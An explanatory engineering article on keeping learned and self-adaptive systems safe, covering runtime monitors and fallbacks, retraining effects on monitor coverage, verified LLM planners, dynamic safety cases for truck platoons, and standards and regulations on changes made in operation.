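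The fallback itself can also cause an accident. If the navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system does not activate when a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt it at any time. A driverless truck has nobody to interrupt its fallback, and if the fallback shuts down because a sensor fails, the learned controller continues without protection. The truck therefore needs a second fallback that does not use the failed sensor, or it has to leave the platoon while its remaining sensors still work.

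Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can do the whole job, because the additional parts cost money and can fail. At 20 m/s, plain cruise control with a gap of 1.5 s keeps the trucks 30 m apart. With the brakes in the example, a learned controller with a switch to a verified fallback could reduce this to about 16 m, and the fuel saved by driving 14 m closer would have to justify the extra system.

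## Learning and updates that change the system in operation

A verified switch can limit what a learned controller does, but test results for the controller and its monitor apply only to the versions tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot may meet every criterion before deployment, but that this evidence may no longer hold once its tasks, hardware, software, users or surroundings change. Learning is a change that developers make on purpose, and how much evidence it invalidates depends on where it happens.

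| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptation loop learns new rules or predictions | Proofs about the old rules, and estimates of how often the truck enters each mode | Proofs about each individual mode |
| Developers retrain or replace a component | Its error rates, its monitor's thresholds, and the share of errors the monitor catches | A fallback that engineers verified for any controller |
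| The truck responds to a failing component | The same as for any update, if it retrains or replaces the component | Proofs about a degraded mode, if engineers verified it for these conditions |

### Learning inside the adaptation loop

The baseline for this field is *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021), a review of 109 papers selected from 6,709. Learning supported the analysis step of the MAPE-K loop in 83 papers, planning in 57 and monitoring in 23, with some papers covering several steps. The systems most often used learning to update their adaptation rules. Only 21 papers discussed open challenges, and just one of those listed guarantees on the results of learning as a challenge. A newer survey, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), sorts work on language models and other generative models by the same MAPE-K steps.

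Learning can also save time. A system may have thousands of possible configurations, too many to verify while it is running, so a learner predicts which ones are promising and the verifier checks only those. In *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (2021), Gheibi, Weyns and Quin studied what this shortcut does to the final decision. Their example is a wireless sensor network with 4,096 configurations that tries to lose as few data packets as possible:

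1. A linear regression predicts the packet loss of every configuration.
2. The system discards those with a prediction above a cut-off.
3. A statistical model checker simulates the remaining ones and estimates their packet loss.
4. The system selects the configuration with the lowest estimate.

The regression may discard the best configuration by mistake. Gheibi and colleagues proved that the error for the selected configuration is, with a certain confidence, at most

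√(*r* + *δ*) + *κ*

where *r* is the regression's mean squared error on its training data, *δ* allows for the difference between training data and new data, and *κ* is the model checker's own error. Without the regression, the bound would be *κ* alone. The confidence falls too. With the settings in their experiment, it drops from 90% to at most 81%.

The network ran for 200 cycles, with the first 30 used only for training. After that, the best remaining configuration lost on average 2.1 percentage points more packets than the best of all 4,096, and 10.4 points more in the worst cycle. Both differences are within the bound, but the bound is loose. One part of *δ* is 2*Uκ*, where *U* is the highest possible packet loss. With *U* = 100 and *κ* = 1, the bound cannot fall below √200 + 1, or about 15 points, however much training data there is. The proof also assumes independent data from an unchanging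 source, which successive cycles of one network are unlikely to provide.

Having a learner narrow the options before a verifier checks them tolerates the learner's mistakes better when the limit concerns safety rather than a quality such as packet loss. As with a Simplex switch, the mistakes can reduce performance but not safety, provided that the verifier is reliable. Suppose that a truck has 1,000 combinations of gap and control mode, of which 50 are safe at the moment. If the learner keeps an unsafe one, the verifier rejects it and the truck loses some computing time. If the learner discards a safe one, the truck may end up with a longer gap than necessary. If it discards all 50, the verifier has nothing to approve and the truck needs its fallback.

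### Verifying before or after the learned choice

A learner can also make the choice and leave the verifier to accept or reject it. Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan (2020), in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*, designed such a system for a street fair in L'Aquila with about 25,000 visitors, where battery-powered sensors track free parking spaces and seats. Reinforcement learning picks one of three ways to organise the network. A probabilistic model checker then calculates whether energy use and data traffic will stay within their limits. If not, the checker rejects the choice, the learner receives negative feedback, and the system requests another.

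Trying again after a rejection does not weaken this check, because the model checker calculates the same answer every time. The check's weak point is its input model, which includes neural network forecasts of how the sensors will behave. If a forecast is wrong, the model checker can approve a choice that is acceptable in the model but fails in reality.

*A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems* (2018), by Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues, describes a system of wearable sensors that has to detect a medical emergency within 250 ms. Engineers verify a model of the system, build a prototype, and then let software search the operating data for better adaptation rules, for example about when a low battery justifies a different sampling rate. The proof doesn't cover rules found later, so if the sensors adopted one immediately, they would run without the 250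 ms guarantee. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore revise the model and check it again whenever they add new rules.

The last safety check has to come after the last learned decision. This is easy to arrange when a truck chooses between a few modes, but harder when it learns continuously, because each small revision of a rule needs another check.

### A better network with a less useful monitor

Developers who retrain a network usually measure whether it has improved. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed that they can misjudge the vehicle's safety, and even whether it has become safer, if they multiply the network's new error rate by the share of errors that the monitor is known to miss.

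They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages. The monitor was the same throughout, a conventional program that uses laser measurements and brakes before an imminent collision. Each version of the network drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor, and the researchers then replayed the trips with it. They defined the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes that it prevents. With twice the normal number of cars on the road, two of the versions compare as follows:

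| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. With the monitor, it also did worse than version 2 at the other three traffic levels. If engineers had kept using the coverage they measured for version 2, they would have underestimated version 5's average crash rate by 39%.

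These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that it can happen. The monitor still helped every version, although in the simulation its unnecessary braking could not cause a crash. They conclude that engineers have to assess the network and its monitor together after every change, which takes far more work than assessing them separately.

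An improvement can backfire. Suppose a truck's camera network makes two kinds of dangerous error. In the first, it loses a tracked vehicle for several frames, and the monitor catches 95% of these cases. In the second, it never detects a vehicle, and the monitor catches only 20%. The table gives the errors per million encounters with other vehicles.

| Error | Old network | Not caught | Retrained network | Not caught |
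|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle vanishes | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Vehicle never detected | 20 | 16 | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 50 | 25 |

Retraining halves the number of errors from 100 to 50, but the monitor's coverage falls from 80% to 50%, so the truck is exposed to 25 uncaught errors instead of 20. An engineer who assumed that coverage was still 80% would expect only 10.

The retrained network is worse because it produces more of the errors that the monitor rarely catches. If both kinds of error had become rarer and the monitor still caught the same share of each, the truck would be safer even if overall coverage fell. Engineers should therefore compare the versions separately for each kind of error, as far as they can tell the kinds apart.

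Measuring the total is slow because engineers need about 14 million independent encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per million at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same recordings can reduce that number, since differences between recordings no longer add noise to the comparison.

### Releasing an update

Terrosi and colleagues do not describe a release process. For a fleet of trucks, a reasonable one would be:

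1. Treat the network, its monitor, the thresholds and the error rates in the risk model as one package with one version number. The truck's ConSert should name this version, so that the guarantee lapses if any part differs.
2. Refit the monitor. Activation boxes and the error bounds of an uncertainty wrapper describe the old network, so engineers have to calculate them again. SafeML needs new reference data if the training images have changed.
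3. Retest the network and monitor together, for each type of vehicle and each condition. Measure how often errors repeat from frame to frame, and recalculate the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost that Guerin and colleagues defined.
4. Simulate the complete truck. A new controller may trigger the fallback more often, which raises the risk from emergency braking.
5. Run the new version in shadow mode. It receives live sensor data on trucks in service, but the old version keeps control. Record every disagreement.
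6. Release the new version to a few trucks, at a long gap first. Decide beforehand which results will stop the release.
7. Keep the complete old package on the truck for a rollback.

Unless an assessor has approved this type of change in advance, the package also needs a new approval before step 6.

The tests in step 3 need fresh data. Suppose an inadequate network has a 1% chance of passing. If developers try 20 such versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Reusing the same images adds another problem, because developers gradually select versions that happen to suit those images.

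In shadow mode, 1,000 trucks that each meet 100 vehicles a day can reach 14 million encounters in about 140 days. Shadow mode works well for a camera network because engineers can compare the network's output with radar. It is less informative about a controller. If the new controller had braked earlier, the truck would have been somewhere else a second later, so the data recorded from then on do not show what would have happened. Comparing the two versions also does not reveal vehicles that both miss.

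A rollback has to restore the old monitor along with the old network, since nobody has tested the old network with the new monitor. The truck should switch versions while parked, or at least at a gap that is safe without the camera. Sometimes the old version is no longer acceptable, for example because the update corrected a dangerous error or a new type of trailer has since come onto the market. The truck then has to use a degraded mode until a corrected version is ready.

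### When a repair is worth its cost

If a truck's camera network starts to fail in snow, the operator can retrain it, replace it with another network, or degrade the service by driving at a longer gap. Casimiro and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework*, treat this choice as an adaptation decision. They estimate how much the component would improve separately from how much that improvement would benefit the whole system, then use a probabilistic model checker to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Separate estimates are useful because a large gain in accuracy may do little for the system. For example, a network that recognises vehicles better in snow doesn't help a truck that never platoons in winter.

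Their application is fraud detection, where both errors and repairs cost money. A truck also has a risk limit, and any option that exceeds it should be excluded before anyone compares costs. Suppose this rules out driving on with the failing network, and winter will last another 60 days. Driving at a 1.5 s gap costs 10 units of fuel a day. Retraining costs 300 units per truck and takes 20 days, during which the truck has to keep the 1.5 s gap. After that, false alarms cost only 1 unit a day.

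- Degrading until spring costs 60 × 10 = 600 units.
- Retraining costs 300 + 20 × 10 + 40 × 1 = 540 units.

Retraining is slightly cheaper unless winter ends within 53 days. But if the retrained network fails its release tests, the operator has paid 300 units and still has to keep the long gap, for a total of 900. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected cost of retraining is 0.8 × 540 + 0.2 × 900 = 612 units, which makes degrading the better choice. A spare network for snow, tested in advance with its own monitor, would avoid the delay and most of this uncertainty.

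In practice, these numbers are hard to obtain. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (2025) gives three reasons: developers usually have only a few examples of the new conditions, they don't know how far the data will shift, and they struggle to estimate the cost of poor performance. The paper proposes a cautious rule, according to Cash App's summary. It recommends retraining only if a chosen quantile of the predicted cost is lower with retraining than without. In the truck example, the 90th-percentile cost is 900 units for retraining and 600 for degrading, so the rule would also advise against retraining.

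A truck that retrained its camera network on the road would need correct labels for the images. It could use the radar's detections as labels, but the network would then learn to ignore whatever the radar misses, and the two sensors' errors would no longer be independent. Any safety argument that multiplies their error rates would no longer be valid, even if the camera network had become more accurate.

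The adaptation loop can also need repair, because its predictions may be wrong. *Verify, Augment, Improve*, by Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, proposes repairing self-adaptation by automatically adding knowledge from its mistakes. Each addition changes how the loop makes decisions, so earlier proofs about its decisions need rechecking.

### An approval step in the loop

RoboSAPIENS, a European project on robots that adapt to unforeseen changes, builds this check into the loop by adding a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, which turns MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), the step is meant to verify and validate a proposed adaptation against the safety requirements before the robot applies it. The project is developing the approach on four real robots.

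For example, a robot that dismantles old laptops may find a screw that will not turn. It analyses the failure and plans to use more force or a different tool. The Legitimate step then tests the plan in simulation, and the robot carries it out only if it passes. A separate trustworthiness checker sits between the loop and the robot, because the approval may rest on a wrong assumption about the situation. The checker is also needed when the loop experiments. Measuring how a ship handles, for instance, may require sailing a zigzag course, which is safe only with enough clear water around the ship.

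The evidence so far is mostly about how to build and test the approval step:

- *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) generates altered ship routes that should trigger an adaptation, in order to test whether the loop picks a suitable one and verifies it properly. At that time, the project was still at an early stage of implementing the loop.
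- *UAMTERS* (2026) examines the test suites that the Legitimate step depends on. It uses mutation analysis, in which developers plant faults in software and count how many of them the tests detect.
- *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers the adaptation controller of a laptop-unscrewing robot. The requirements include that the controller answers every request for an image, can reach the planning step, and never gets stuck there.

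The last of these concerns the logic of the loop. A controller can meet all these requirements and still plan to press too hard on a battery. The main question is how often the step approves a dangerous plan. The mutation analysis comes closer to measuring this, but planted faults may differ from a real planner's mistakes.

An approval step also takes time. A laptop robot can wait while a simulation runs, but a truck would need its emergency responses approved before it joins a platoon.

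### Language models as planners

Developers have begun to use language models for the planning step. These models can propose actions that nobody anticipated, so a separate check becomes more important. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between several components. In its main example, a simulated web service can add servers or simplify its pages. If the response time exceeds 750 ms, a fast controller applies a fixed rule. Otherwise, a language model looks up similar past events, predicts the effect of an action with a separate model, and proposes a plan. A verifier rejects the plan if it breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum of three servers.

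In a second test, on a system that itself uses machine learning, POLARIS reduced median response time by 27% and disruptive switches by 87% compared with an existing method. These are good performance results, but neither test involves physical safety. Software can easily count servers, but to check a limit such as "keep a safe gap on this road", it needs the evidence about brakes and grip that makes platooning difficult.

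A stronger form of checking appears in Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*. Their main test is a simulated robot that has to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 30% chance of slipping sideways. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes a list of general rules, such as moving closer to the next goal unless the robot could slip into the obstacle's path.
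2. A probabilistic model checker calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement on a few small maps.
3. If a requirement fails, the language model receives the situations where failure is most likely, with the rule that applied there, and revises the list. Software then tries small edits to the best lists.
4. Before every run on a new map, the system checks its stored lists on that map. It uses one only if it meets all the requirements.

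The rules from one language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, passed in about 90% of new maps, most of them larger than the maps it had seen. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed in 77% of randomly generated maps and 60% of maps with a regular layout. Feedback made a large difference, since the language model's first attempts, before revision, passed in 76% of the random maps and 43% of the regular ones.

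When no stored list passes, the system generates a new one. In one set of 36 test runs, stored lists were enough for 30 or 31, depending on the initial collection, and new lists raised the number to 34 or 35. The system postponed the rest. In a version of Pac-Man, no list passed on games longer than 20 steps, so the success on maps doesn't carry over to every task.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 s, and generating a new one took 808 s. A truck at 25 m/s would travel about 68 m during the check and 20 km while a new list was generated. The truck could check a stored plan before joining a platoon and stay out if the plan fails, but once it is in the platoon, it can't delay its response when another vehicle cuts in. The requirements are also far too weak for a truck, since the robot only has to avoid the obstacle with a probability of 70% on the way to each goal.

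Still, Arya and colleagues do not need to trust the language model, because a bad list fails the check and never controls the robot. The guarantee depends instead on the model of the surroundings. If the real robot slips on 40% of its moves, a list that passed the check assuming 30% may be unsafe.

Searching for a plan makes such errors more dangerous. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways to verify robot behaviour, argues that a low average error is not enough for a check that decides what a robot may do, because the search for a good score tends to find the cases where the score is wrong. A planner that tries dozens of lists may settle on one that passes only because the model underestimates slipping near walls. The survey also finds that checks closer to the model they judge need fewer resources but are harder to trust, which is a reason not to let a second language model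 approve the first one's plans. Even with an exact model checker, the robot has to keep comparing its actual slip rate with the rate in the model, and stop using a plan when the two no longer match.

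## Keeping the safety case valid and getting it approved

A safety case rests on assumptions about brakes, radio links, weather and error rates, and it can become wrong if any of these change after an assessor has approved it. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Tim Kelly and John McDermid point out that standards demand revisions but offer little advice on how to make them. A single change can have a "ripple effect", because requirements, arguments and evidence depend on each other. If nobody traces these effects, the documented safety case increasingly differs from the real one. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli quotes the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which called the result "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

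### Turning assumptions into indicators

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a remedy in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). A dynamic safety case receives data from the system in operation and changes when the data contradict it. Habli describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Identify: engineers look for the uncertain points in the argument and choose quantities that would reveal a problem, such as traffic density.
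2. Monitor: the system collects these quantities, along with maintenance data and incident reports.
3. Analyse: software compares them with thresholds and updates the confidence in each claim.
4. Respond: rules that engineers wrote in advance change the system, the argument or both.

For example, one rule might remove the part of an argument that depends on a failed assumption, and another might create an urgent task for an engineer to re-examine the evidence.

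An assumption such as "the aircraft rarely leaves the runway" is too vague for software to check. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the metric applies. One of the paper's indicators is that at most one aircraft leaves the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. Indicators related to safety are called safety performance indicators.

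An indicator for accidents reacts slowly. Even if the true rate were ten times the target, a second aircraft would leave the runway only after 200,000 operations on average. Engineers therefore also attach indicators to the causes of accidents and to failures of the protective measures, which both occur more often than accidents.

### One platoon assumption, from argument to revised claim

In a platoon, the safe gap between vehicles depends partly on the radio link. *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP* (Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo) presents contracts for a following truck that specify this dependence. In these contracts, a message counts as late after 50 ms and lost after 100 ms.

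| Late or lost data within one second | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 radio messages | 5 m |
| 4 to 6 radio messages | 10 m |
| More than 6 radio messages, own sensors working | 20 m, with adaptive cruise control |
| More than 3 readings from the truck's own sensors | 30 m, with ordinary cruise control |

(The published ranges overlap at three messages.)

The safety case includes the claim that a 5 m gap is safe, assuming that no more than three messages are late or lost in any second. The runtime manager, which is software on the truck, counts these messages. If a fourth is late or lost within a second, the truck widens its gap to 10 m without waiting for an engineer. The runtime manager also records the violation and passes it to the safety case as evidence against the contract in those conditions.

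One violation does not refute the safety case, because engineers expect the radio to fail occasionally. As an illustration, suppose they assumed two violations per 1,000 hours of driving at 5 m, and so expect ten in 5,000 hours. If the assumption is right, the count will exceed 17 in only about 1.4% of such periods, so they choose 17 as the threshold.

The fleet records 25 violations, which triggers the planned response:

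- The operator immediately restricts all trucks to a gap of 10 m.
- The safety case marks the 5 m claim as unsupported, together with every claim that depends on it.
- An engineer examines the recordings and finds that 20 of the 25 violations happened in tunnels.

The engineers now claim that a gap of 5 m is safe only outside tunnels, and the trucks must keep 10 m inside them. Each truck's certificate also needs runtime evidence that there is no tunnel ahead, and an assessor has to approve the new argument. The engineers need fresh data to confirm the revised claim, because they chose the restriction after seeing that only five violations occurred outside tunnels.

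This indicator can detect only a problem with the radio. The contracts also accept any truck that can brake at between 5 and 8 m/s². If the truck behind has the weakest permitted brakes and the truck in front has the strongest, a 5 m gap is too short above about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h), even with no reaction time. At highway speed, the trucks could therefore collide even if every message arrived. Medawar and colleagues acknowledge that such a contract is incomplete, because safety also depends on the vehicles, the weather and the road. Engineers should therefore also count near misses, such as gaps that shrink to 2 m under braking, whatever the cause. A rise in near misses can reveal a false assumption that nobody had written down.

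### Gradual drift in an aircraft with a learned component

Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which operators relax a protective measure to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the risk rises unnoticed. They compare this to drivers keeping up with speeding traffic.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, like the one with TaxiNet. If the runway markings are obscured, the aircraft should stop relying on the network. This protective measure worked in 24 of 32 tests during development, or 75%. Suppose operators then let the aircraft stray further before it disengages the network, to reduce its time on the runway. In the next ten operations, the measure fails four times.

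Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by the original definition, because a relaxed definition would hide the effect of the change. Combining the tests with the new data gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The estimated probability of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the modelled probability of leaving the side of the runway rises by a factor of 1.49, from 1.6·10⁻⁵ to 2.4·10⁻⁵. The official risk category remains "low", so a reviewer who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4·10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the approved value and above the permitted limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

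The example miscounts the measure's successes. It treats the six operations without a failure as successes, yet it assumes the markings were obscured only four times. The measure was then needed only four times and failed every time. On that reading, its success rate is 24/36, or 67%, and the risk from obscured markings rises by 78% instead of 52%.

The threshold is also too sensitive. Denney and Pai allow two failures in ten operations, but a measure that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of samples. With 100 operations and a threshold of 34 failures, false alarms would fall below 2%, and the indicator would still detect a rise in the failure rate to 40% about 87% of the time.

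Engineers also need to decide in advance how to respond to an increase in risk. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) says they can strengthen the protective measures, or accept the risk if it stays below the limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, they must stop operation. These decisions use data from many missions, while a separate risk assessment during each mission deals with immediate danger.

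### How ENTRUST completes the argument automatically

ENTRUST produces a new version of the argument each time the system adapts. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) calls this argument an assurance case because it also covers requirements other than safety. The argument is written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence.

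Engineers start from a safety case template whose main claim is that the system always meets its requirements. Two smaller claims support it: the current configuration meets the requirements, and if it stops meeting them, the controller will switch to a configuration that does. The template has blanks for the configuration and for evidence that does not exist yet.

| Stage | What the evidence shows | Source |
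|---|---|---|
| Development | The controller never gets stuck and completes each step it starts | Model checking |
| Development | The controller selects the fail-safe configuration if it finds no other in time | Model checking |
| Development | The software that runs the controller works correctly | Tests |
| Each adaptation | The new configuration meets the remaining requirements | Probabilistic model checking with current measurements |

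The first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 m it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 J for its sensors. Among the configurations that achieve this, it chooses the one with the best balance of energy and speed. If it finds none within 2 s, it must stop.

At first, the vehicle travels at 2.8 m/s using sensors 2 and 3. Then sensor 3 slows from four measurements a second to one. ENTRUST checks seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds, or 147 configurations, and selects sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s. These sensors take five and four measurements a second and use 3 J and 2.4 J for each, so their measurements over 10 m require about

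(5 × 3 + 4 × 2.4) × 10/3.2 ≈ 77 J

Switching sensors uses a little more. The model checker predicts 21 accurate measurements. ENTRUST completes the argument by filling in the blanks with this result and the new configuration. The part about the fail-safe stays the same because its proof holds for every configuration. ENTRUST also stores each version so an auditor can later see why the vehicle chose a configuration.

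The test covered 2,100 s of simulated time, during which sensors degraded and recovered several times. If the vehicle had kept its initial configuration, it would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 m in three of these periods. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 120 experiments with three to six sensors and random energy figures. ENTRUST found a suitable configuration whenever one existed.

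The second study uses a currency trading system with six services and two providers for each, giving 64 configurations. A transaction must succeed with a probability of at least 90%, and the services must respond within 5 s in total. If the system finds no suitable configuration within 2 s, it places no order. When the reliability of its market data provider fell from 97.6% to 90%, the system switched to a provider with 99.5% reliability. This left enough margin to also use a faster but slightly less reliable analysis service.

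Checking all configurations took less than 1.5 s for the vehicle and less than 2 s for the trading system. Each proof during development took less than 12 minutes. But computing time grows exponentially. Six sensors at 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations, and checking them would take 13 s even at 10 ms each. Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. A truck at 25 m/s travels 50 m in 2 s, so a platoon would need most of its arguments ready in advance.

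These studies show that software can keep an argument consistent with a changing configuration. They provide little evidence about preventing injuries, because the vehicle's fail-safe only prevents it from travelling too far without measurements, and the trading system has no physical hazards. ENTRUST also relies on engineers having identified the right requirements and on the underlying system carrying out commands correctly. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have the industrial evidence needed to approach a regulator.

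### What automated maintenance leaves to engineers

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to using software to update safety cases. In industry, engineers still did this work by hand.

Fifteen of the 26 approaches find only the parts of a safety case that a change affects directly and do not follow the consequences through the rest of the argument. Most also flag parts that are still valid, which wastes engineers' time. Only two quantify the effect, and nine give no guidance on how to revise the affected parts.

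The approaches that work during operation, including ENTRUST, respond to changes in certain configuration parameters but not to new hazards or requirements. None of the 26 approaches handles a changed assumption about the system's surroundings, so an engineer has to check every argument that depends on that assumption. In the platoon example, the software could count the lost messages and raise the alarm, but an engineer had to recognise that tunnels were the cause and rewrite the claim.

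*Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) addresses platoons and robot fleets that can combine their services in too many ways to assess in advance. The approach divides the safety case into modules and rechecks the assumptions from development during operation. But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) still describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

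### IEC 61508 discourages reconfiguration but does not ban it

Trapp reads IEC 61508 as ruling out dynamic reconfiguration, but its wording is milder. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and grades software techniques for each. The 1997 draft of its software part, IEC (1997), contains these grades:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
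| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Revalidating the complete system after a modification | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

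The full wording of the lowest grade is "positively not recommended". Developers who use a technique with this grade should explain why during safety planning. The 2010 edition kept this grade for dynamic reconfiguration at SIL 2 to 4.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, treats these tables as guidance. Developers may use other techniques that meet the spirit of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate. A manufacturer can therefore argue for reconfiguration, but from a weak starting position.

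How an adaptation is classified also matters. A truck that widens its gap when the radio fails could count as graceful degradation, which the standard highly recommends at SIL 3 and 4. Moving the truck's control software to another computer after a fault is more clearly dynamic reconfiguration.

Developers can justify existing software with records of its operation, an established method called a proven-in-use argument. According to the 61508 Association, they have to document the operating hours, the faults and the exact versions, and show that the new use resembles the old one. If they combine hours from several versions, they need a quantitative justification. This is a problem for a neural network that developers retrain every few weeks, because each version has little operating history of its own.

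### Other standards and regulations

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires a safety case that matches the current system. Cârlan and colleagues note that the standard calls for analyzing each change and then updating the safety case, but offers no concrete technique for either. Two newer documents deal with errors that occur without a fault, such as a neural network failing to detect a pale trailer. ISO 21448 (2022) requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field and evaluate newly discovered risks. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to artificial intelligence in vehicles and includes measures for its operation. Under both, manufacturers can use evidence from the road to develop a new version, but neither allows a vehicle to approve its own changes.

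UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to a dynamic safety case. It requires safety performance indicators that test whether the claims in the safety case hold in practice. Cârlan and colleagues report that it also requires manufacturers to update the safety case when the design or the intended surroundings change, and that it recommends analysing the effect of reconfigurations.

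In aviation, ASTM F3269 covers designs in which a monitor switches from a complex function, such as a learned controller, to a verified fallback. The monitor's measurements determine when to switch but do not change the safety argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes learning in operation, though the agency does expect operators to record data for continuous safety assessment. Calinescu and colleagues reported in 2018 that British rules allowed functions such as collision avoidance to adapt themselves on unmanned aircraft of up to 20 kg, provided the aircraft stayed within sight of a human operator.

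The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine could foreseeably evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety-related decisions. The regulation matters more for factory robots than for trucks, since road vehicles have their own approval rules.

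The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest procedure for approving changes in advance. A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers both manual changes and those that software makes automatically. This fits Trapp and Schneider's expectation that authorities will accept checks more readily if engineers defined them beforehand.

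| Document | Changes in operation | Evidence from operation |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Discouraged at SIL 2 to 4, but possible with a justification | Permitted, as a proven-in-use argument |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No route for a vehicle to approve its own changes | Required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No route for a vehicle to approve its own changes | Included |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Permitted if the safety case covers them | Required, through indicators |
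| ASTM F3269 (2021) | Permitted in the complex function, within the monitor's limits | Used for switching only |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Learning in operation excluded | Expected |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Permitted within foreseen limits, after independent assessment | Recording required |
| FDA guidance (2024) | Permitted within an authorised plan | Permitted, as the plan specifies |

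The Machinery Regulation is law, but manufacturers can choose whether to follow UL 4600 unless a law or contract requires it. Every permission in the table requires the manufacturer to define either the permitted changes or the limits that the system must respect.

### Whether a machine may update its own safety argument

Researchers disagree about how much of this work a machine should do. Denney and colleagues describe a traditional view in which engineers should rarely change a safety argument, and if experience in operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. Approval then has a clear meaning, because the assessor knows exactly which argument applies. But if a system has many configurations, a fixed argument has to cover the worst of them.

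A dynamic safety case can also report problems and leave people to fix them. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that uses indicators to evaluate each claim. If a claim fails, developers and operators can update the system to restore the required level of safety. Cârlan (2017), in *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems*, went further and proposed taking an argument that engineers wrote during development and automatically adapting it to new information about the system's surroundings. Denney and Pai expect some changes to be automated and others to be assigned to people as tasks.

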